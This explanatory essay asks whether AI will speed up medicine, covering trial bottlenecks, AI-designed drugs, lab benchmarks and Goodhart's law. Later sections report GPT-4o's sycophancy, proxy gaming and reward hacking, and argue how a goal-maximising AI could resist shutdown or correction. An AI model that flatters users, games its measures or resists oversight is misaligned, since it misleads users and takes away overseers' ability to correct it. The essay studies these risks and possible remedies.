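In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster, objects that Amodei is confusing a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Companies still have to recruit patients, ship the drug and satisfy regulators, no matter how confident they are that it works.

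Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good rat model of it, and 84 per cent of the final, largest trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. The trials are still expensive, even though researchers can better predict which drugs will work. Fractures are uncommon, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

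Amodei argues more convincingly in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Suppose 5 per cent of untreated patients break a bone during a trial. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drug that reduces this to 4 per cent takes about 13,500 patients. If the drug reduces it to 1 per cent, about 560 are enough. With the more effective drug, a company could also enrol all 13,500 patients and get its answer sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, partly because the vaccines had a large effect on a common disease that people caught quickly.

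So Teslo is right that a higher success rate doesn't shorten trials. Osteoporosis drugs, for example, usually pass their trials because the rat model reliably predicts a modest benefit. A much larger effect can shorten trials, but even a very effective drug may have side effects that appear only after five years, and a one-year trial can't show whether a treatment for ageing prevents deaths decades later.

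Trials can finish sooner if regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. For example, bone density could stand in for fractures, but getting it accepted took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process more than on a lack of scientific ability. She also reports that Australian trial sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones, because most early trials there need only an ethics committee's approval. Other countries could adopt that rule without AI.

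Trial length also affects which drugs companies try to develop. About 92 per cent of US approvals for blood cancer drugs rely on short-term surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay slow, the gains may go mainly to diseases where trials produce results quickly.

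### AI-designed drugs in people

Drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a few people, phase 2 looks for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. AI has helped to design drugs that reached the first two:

| Drug | What it is | Stage or result reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | A drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs | Positive phase 2a results |
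| ABS-101 | An antibody that AI designed from scratch | First people received it in May |
| GV20-0251 | An antibody against a target that AI found | Tumours shrank in two melanoma patients whom an earlier immunotherapy had failed |

Rentosertib has the best evidence of the three. Dubach notes that its developer, Insilico Medicine, published the phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. According to the newsletter *Diving into Genetics and Genomics*, patients on the high dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo got worse. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and lasted 12 weeks. A larger and longer trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

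These results show that AI-designed drugs can reach patients and may help them. They are very weak evidence that AI has raised the success rate, because some drugs designed without AI succeed too. Among 20 drugs, a 30 per cent success rate would produce about six successes and a 10 per cent rate about two, so dozens of drugs must complete their trials before the comparison is convincing. As of October 2026, Isomorphic Labs had not begun its first trial.

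AI can now design far more molecules than laboratories can make. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) describes a team at Novartis that used AI to design 15 million possible compounds for Huntington's disease, then made about 60, or one in 250,000. The team's success therefore depends much more on how well it chose those 60 than on whether AI designed 15 million compounds or 150 million.

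### Can AI do a biologist's work?

Amodei's virtual biologist has to do more than design molecules. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a test of 100 routine tasks from wet labs, where scientists work with biological samples. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that OpenAI built the test with Ligo, an enzyme design company, from real experiments. The model being tested receives raw evidence such as microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies growing on plates.

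OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) gives a good reason for testing models on raw data. Earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, but everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short. Reading a blurred image correctly is only the start of a biologist's job, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could run a research programme.

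Choosing the next experiment is closer to what Amodei has in mind. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and gave AI agents only the evidence available at the time. It graded each choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often revealed that they had the relevant knowledge but had lacked the judgement to use it.

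The test may be too harsh, because a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one, and an agent gets little credit for a good alternative. Each agent also attempted each task only once, and both leading companies have since released stronger models. Still, the test measures the skill that would have to improve for AI to raise the success rate of trials. OpenAI has a small internal test of a related skill, called Bio-Probe. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, and the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. With so few results, luck could affect the scores a good deal.

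### Automated laboratories and simulation

AI has done better where it can test an idea, see the result quickly and try again. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed ways of making protein outside living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. This cut the cost of production by 40 per cent. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a separate project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, in which GPT-5 made one method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient.

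These gains in the physical world are evidence that AI can help with more than analysis. But both experiments aimed to improve a number and gave fairly quick results, so they are closer to checkable tasks than to finding the cause of a disease. A 79-fold improvement in one step also doesn't make a whole drug programme 79 times as fast, for the same reason that faster thinking doesn't.

Simulation could save more time, because a computer might replace experiments altogether. Researchers have built "virtual cell" models to predict, for example, how switching off a gene changes a cell's activity. According to Diving into Genetics and Genomics, a 2025 comparison in *Nature Methods* found that simple linear formulas made this kind of prediction just as well as five large models. Newer models may be better, but a cell simulation would have to become reliable enough to replace animal studies, and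 then some human ones, before it removed much of the six years.

Besides running simulations and new experiments, researchers can analyze the large amount of existing data that nobody has examined closely. In October 2026, OpenAI described working with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, using thousands of agents to search data from millions of brain cells for promising leads. More AI can make this kind of analysis much faster, but somebody still has to test each lead.

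### Ideas, evidence and delivery

A lack of ideas is the main limit on progress against Alzheimer's disease, because researchers still don't know what causes it. Amodei expects better measuring tools to reveal the cause, and inventing such tools is the kind of work in which extra intelligence should help most. Many other diseases also lack a treatment. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* cites a catalogue of 17,080 diseases, of which 92 per cent have no approved drug. That figure counts diseases rather than patients, and many of the diseases are very rare. For some of these, a shortage of patients or money for a trial may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas.

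Progress in treating osteoporosis is mainly limited by a lack of evidence. Researchers can already predict fairly well which drugs will work, but they can't afford to prove it. Ageing research lacks both knowledge and evidence. Biologists don't know how to slow ageing much in people, and a trial that waited for deaths would take decades. A reliable early measure of ageing would help more than another thousand candidate drugs, but researchers would first need long studies to check whether it predicts how long people live.

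Progress against tuberculosis depends mainly on delivering known treatments. Antibiotics cure most cases, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year, many of them in places where patients are diagnosed late or can't complete months of treatment. High blood pressure is similar. Cheap drugs have existed for decades, but many people who need them don't take them. These diseases are exceptions to Amodei's view that medicines generally get used once they exist, though he says that eradicating infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality. AI can read chest X-rays in a clinic without a radiologist, but the clinic still needs a supply of antibiotics and someone to make sure patients finish them.

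## From solving problems to maximising health or welfare

A problem comes with a test, and the work is finished once something passes it. For example, a course of antibiotics either clears a patient's tuberculosis or doesn't. "Make people healthier" has no such test, because a population can nearly always become healthier. Before a machine can pursue an open-ended goal like this, somebody has to choose a quantity for it to increase. The Riemann hypothesis requires no such choice, because mathematicians already agree on what a proof is.

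### What counts as health

The World Health Organization defines health as a "state of complete physical, mental, and social well-being". *Health and Disease* mentions the common criticism that this definition is too broad and ill defined to guide policy. Under it, neither a lonely man nor a man with pneumonia is healthy, and there is no way to compare their health.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed a narrower, biological account. As *Health, Illness and Disease* restates it, a person is completely healthy if all their organs make at least their statistically normal contribution to survival or reproduction. If any part contributes less, the person has a disease.

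Health economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They rate a state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, then multiply the rating by the years a person spends in that state. Five years at 0.6 make three QALYs. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* describes QALYs as a rough measure of health that people frequently use as an indicator of welfare, in which case health is itself a proxy for welfare.

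These measures give different results for a man who has a vasectomy because he and his wife want no more children. By the WHO definition, he is probably healthier afterwards, since the couple have one less worry. By Boorse's account, he is less healthy, because part of his body no longer makes its normal contribution to reproduction. His QALYs hardly change, since he will live just as long with no more pain or disability. Even with every fact about this man, a machine could not work out whether the operation improved his health until someone chose a measure.

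The measures also differ on whether health has a maximum. In Boorse's account it does, although he calls a person with nothing wrong at any level "nonexistent". QALYs have no maximum, because another year of good health always adds to the total. Doubling the human lifespan, as Amodei hopes AI will do, would therefore greatly increase QALYs. But if "normal" means normal for a person's age, slowing ordinary ageing would not cure any disease.

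Even the number of sick people depends on definitions. Doctors diagnose hypertension when systolic blood pressure reaches 140, mainly because high blood pressure makes other diseases more likely. *Boundaries of Disease* criticises classifying a risk as a disease. If doctors raised the threshold to 150, many people would stop having hypertension without any change in their bodies.

### What counts as welfare

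Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard types of theory. Hedonists think well-being consists of pleasure, and desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

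*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* mentions a woman who is happy because she falsely believes her husband adores her. A hedonist has to say her life is going well as long as the pleasure lasts. A desire theorist can say it isn't, because she wants her husband to love her, not just to believe that he does. A problem for simple desire theories is that someone who wants only to collect bottle tops, and has thousands, counts as doing very well. On most objective lists, that person is doing badly.

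These differences would matter much more if a powerful machine were maximising one of the quantities. The easiest way to increase pleasure might be to give people a drug, and the easiest way to satisfy their desires might be to persuade them to want less.

Maximising a population's welfare also requires adding up welfare across people, and there is no agreed unit for this. Suppose a policy raises Ann's welfare by 3 points on her scale and lowers Ben's by 2 on his. The total rises by 1 if their points are worth the same, but falls by 1 of Ann's points if each of Ben's is worth two of hers. Even with a common unit, populations can rank differently by total and by average welfare. Ten people at 9 points each have a total of 90, while a hundred people at 1 point each have a total of 100 but an average of only 1.

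More intelligence might improve the arguments about these choices, and models are getting better at rating philosophical arguments. But people can agree on all the facts about Ann and Ben and still disagree about the policy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers who try to give AI human values rarely define "values" at all.

### What strong optimisation does to a proxy

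Once someone has chosen a goal, they usually still need a proxy for it. Suppose a health ministry compares many programmes by a measured benefit M = G + ε, where G is the true benefit and ε is measurement error. G and ε are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the ministry picks a programme that scored 4, then

expected true benefit = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ε)) = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

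The true benefit and the error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score.

The ministry will be disappointed, but it made the right choice, because a programme that scored 3 would be expected to deliver only 1.5. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to handle, because ordinary statistics can correct for it. Here the ministry only has to halve every score.

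Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, higher scores can correspond to lower true values among the top scorers.

A different invented example shows how searching harder can then do harm. Suppose the ministry measures benefits exactly, except that typing errors give one programme in a thousand a score of 100, whatever its true benefit. The ministry always picks the programme with the highest score.

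| Programmes compared | Chance that the winner is a typing error | Average true benefit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

Comparing more programmes helps at first, but eventually the ministry does no better than picking at random. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same rise and fall in a wide range of simulated environments. A more capable machine can search more options, so it may be more likely to find the errors.

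### Ambulances, emergency departments and flattery

The errors in the ministry's case were accidental, but people who have to meet a target can also create errors deliberately. In England, ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be life-threatening within eight minutes. The target had a sound medical basis, since people whose hearts have stopped are more likely to survive if help comes sooner. From 2002, the government published ratings that depended heavily on the target, and the chief executives of failing services could lose their jobs. The number of services that met the target rose from three to 26, out of about 30, in four years (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*).

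Some of that improvement was false. About a third of services had "corrected" their response times, and one service's records had a large spike at eight minutes. Staff alleged that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time. A common view was that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. But the corrections added at most 6 percentage points, while performance had improved by up to 20, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the gain was real.

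Real gains can give way to false ones over time. In 2009, New Zealand told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (2019), Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues studied four hospitals and found that gaming increased after the target had produced its real benefits. Staff recorded patients as having left when they hadn't, or moved them to short-stay units to stop the clock. In *If Gaming is the Problem, Is "Complexity Thinking" the Answer?* (2020), the same researchers estimate that the early changes probably saved hundreds of lives. After about 18 months, emergency departments could do little more without help from the rest of the hospital, and as patient numbers grew, they could meet the target only through gaming and other harmful practices.

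AI companies have had similar trouble using user approval as a proxy for what is good for users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Before release, automated tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

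The effects of a flawed proxy can also transfer from one setting to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. The reward for the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Yet during training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality as in responses with it. Mentioning goblins was harmless, but a habit of overstating how well treatments work could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

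### Would a more intelligent machine choose the right goal?

A sufficiently intelligent machine would probably understand that people want better health rather than better statistics, but it could know this without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's hopes very well without wanting to fulfil them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls the general point the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating it as evidence that bad goals are likely.

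Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do so too. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the machine might be able to revise its goals but have no motive to do so. If its only goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips. This reply is convincing for a machine with a single fixed goal, but less so for one with conflicting goals, because it would have a reason to think about which goal matters most.

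Some moral realists, who believe there are objective moral truths, have a stronger objection. If a superintelligent machine could discover those truths, and if sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily motivates whoever makes the judgement, then the machine would be motivated to act morally. Philosophers call the second assumption internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

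Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An ethics professor might write excellent papers on honesty but feel no reluctance to lie. A strict internalist would say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge lying to be wrong, but the professor would still lie. Similarly, a machine could answer moral questions perfectly and then ignore its answers. Internalism would imply only that those answers weren't genuine moral judgements, so the machine could still harm people.

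A more practical objection is that machines may learn values as they become competent. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that language models differ from the single-minded maximisers in older thought experiments because they absorb human norms by learning to predict human writing, which is full of promises, excuses and accusations. The essay acknowledges that models bluff, flatter and cut corners, but describes these failings as recognisably human. An earlier essay, *Alignment By Default*, gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI would be aligned with human values without special effort.

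Some evidence suggests that good behaviour transfers. In Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers trained two versions of a model in the same way, except that 5 per cent of one version's training rewarded good behaviour in conversations about health. That version did better on 17 tests of behaviour outside health, including tests for deception and for cheating on code. But across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different tests of good behaviour correlated at only about 0.11, whereas Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 for tests of ability. The comparison is rough, since the models and methods differed, but it suggests that good behaviour is much less of a single trait than ability is.

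The values also depend on what people put into the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose 15 traits to reward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models behaved better when their pretraining included more text about AI behaving well, and that the effect lasted through later training. These results make it more plausible that a machine can learn decent values, but they don't suggest that an intelligent machine would have them regardless of its training.

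Human values would not be enough to protect a health target from manipulation. The people who altered the ambulance records when their jobs depended on the numbers had human values. A machine that learned everything people value would also learn that people disagree about what health and welfare are.

### Why an unbounded goal is a reason to resist being stopped

A machine that chooses whatever actions it expects to produce the most QALYs has a reason to acquire more money, laboratories and computing power, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake, because they would let it produce more QALYs. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death. If it expects to add a million QALYs a year, it expects each year of shutdown to mean a million fewer QALYs. It has a reason to stop people from changing its goal too, since that would also reduce the QALYs it expects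 to produce.

Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same means. He adds that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or that faces rivals of similar power. The argument also applies only to the extent that a system chooses its actions by their effect on some quantity, which is at best a loose description of current language models.

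### Limits, doubt and human decisions

One remedy is to give the machine a bounded goal, such as halving malaria deaths in one district within a fixed budget. This turns part of an open-ended goal back into a problem whose solution can be tested. Bostrom points out that even "make 32 paperclips" may not be bounded enough. A machine that maximises its chance of success could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32. It would need an instruction to stop once it was, say, 99 per cent sure.

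People can also limit how hard a machine searches. *Embedded Agency* explains that "optimizing too hard" leads away from typical cases, where the proxy is most reliable. The ministry in the table would have done much better if it had stopped at 100 programmes instead of 10,000. In practice, though, it would not know how common the typing errors were, so it could only guess where to stop.

Another remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent to do well under the worst reward that correlates with the proxy to a given degree. Suppose one plan scores 10, 9 and −8 on three plausible measures of welfare, and another scores 6, 5 and 5. A machine that maximised the first measure would choose the first plan, while one that maximised the lowest score would choose the second. This protects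 people only if at least one of the measures captures the harm.

Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it calculates that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 7 − 3 = 4 units on average. If someone who always judges correctly can veto the plan, the harm never happens and the average rises to 7. If that person judges correctly with probability q, then

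average with a veto = 7q − 3(1 − q) = 10q − 3

This is more than 4 only if q is above 0.7. The machine therefore loses its reason to accept a veto once it rates its own judgement at least as good as the person's, even if it is wrong. Developers can also train models directly to accept correction. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this, but found that accepting correction was still a relative weakness of recent models.

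A third remedy is for people to manage the open-ended goal themselves and give machines only the problems along the way, such as finding a molecule that binds to a protein or predicting which clinics will run out of antibiotics. After each stage, people would decide whether the results were still improving health and what to do next. These reviews would add some delay, but in medicine it would often be small compared with the years a trial takes.

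Human decisions help only if people are willing to overrule good numbers and to change a measure once it stops working. People at OpenAI made the final decision about GPT-4o and trusted users' ratings over their testers' doubts. New Zealand kept its six-hour target in place as gaming increased, and Tenbensel and colleagues now recommend that governments keep adapting their targets.
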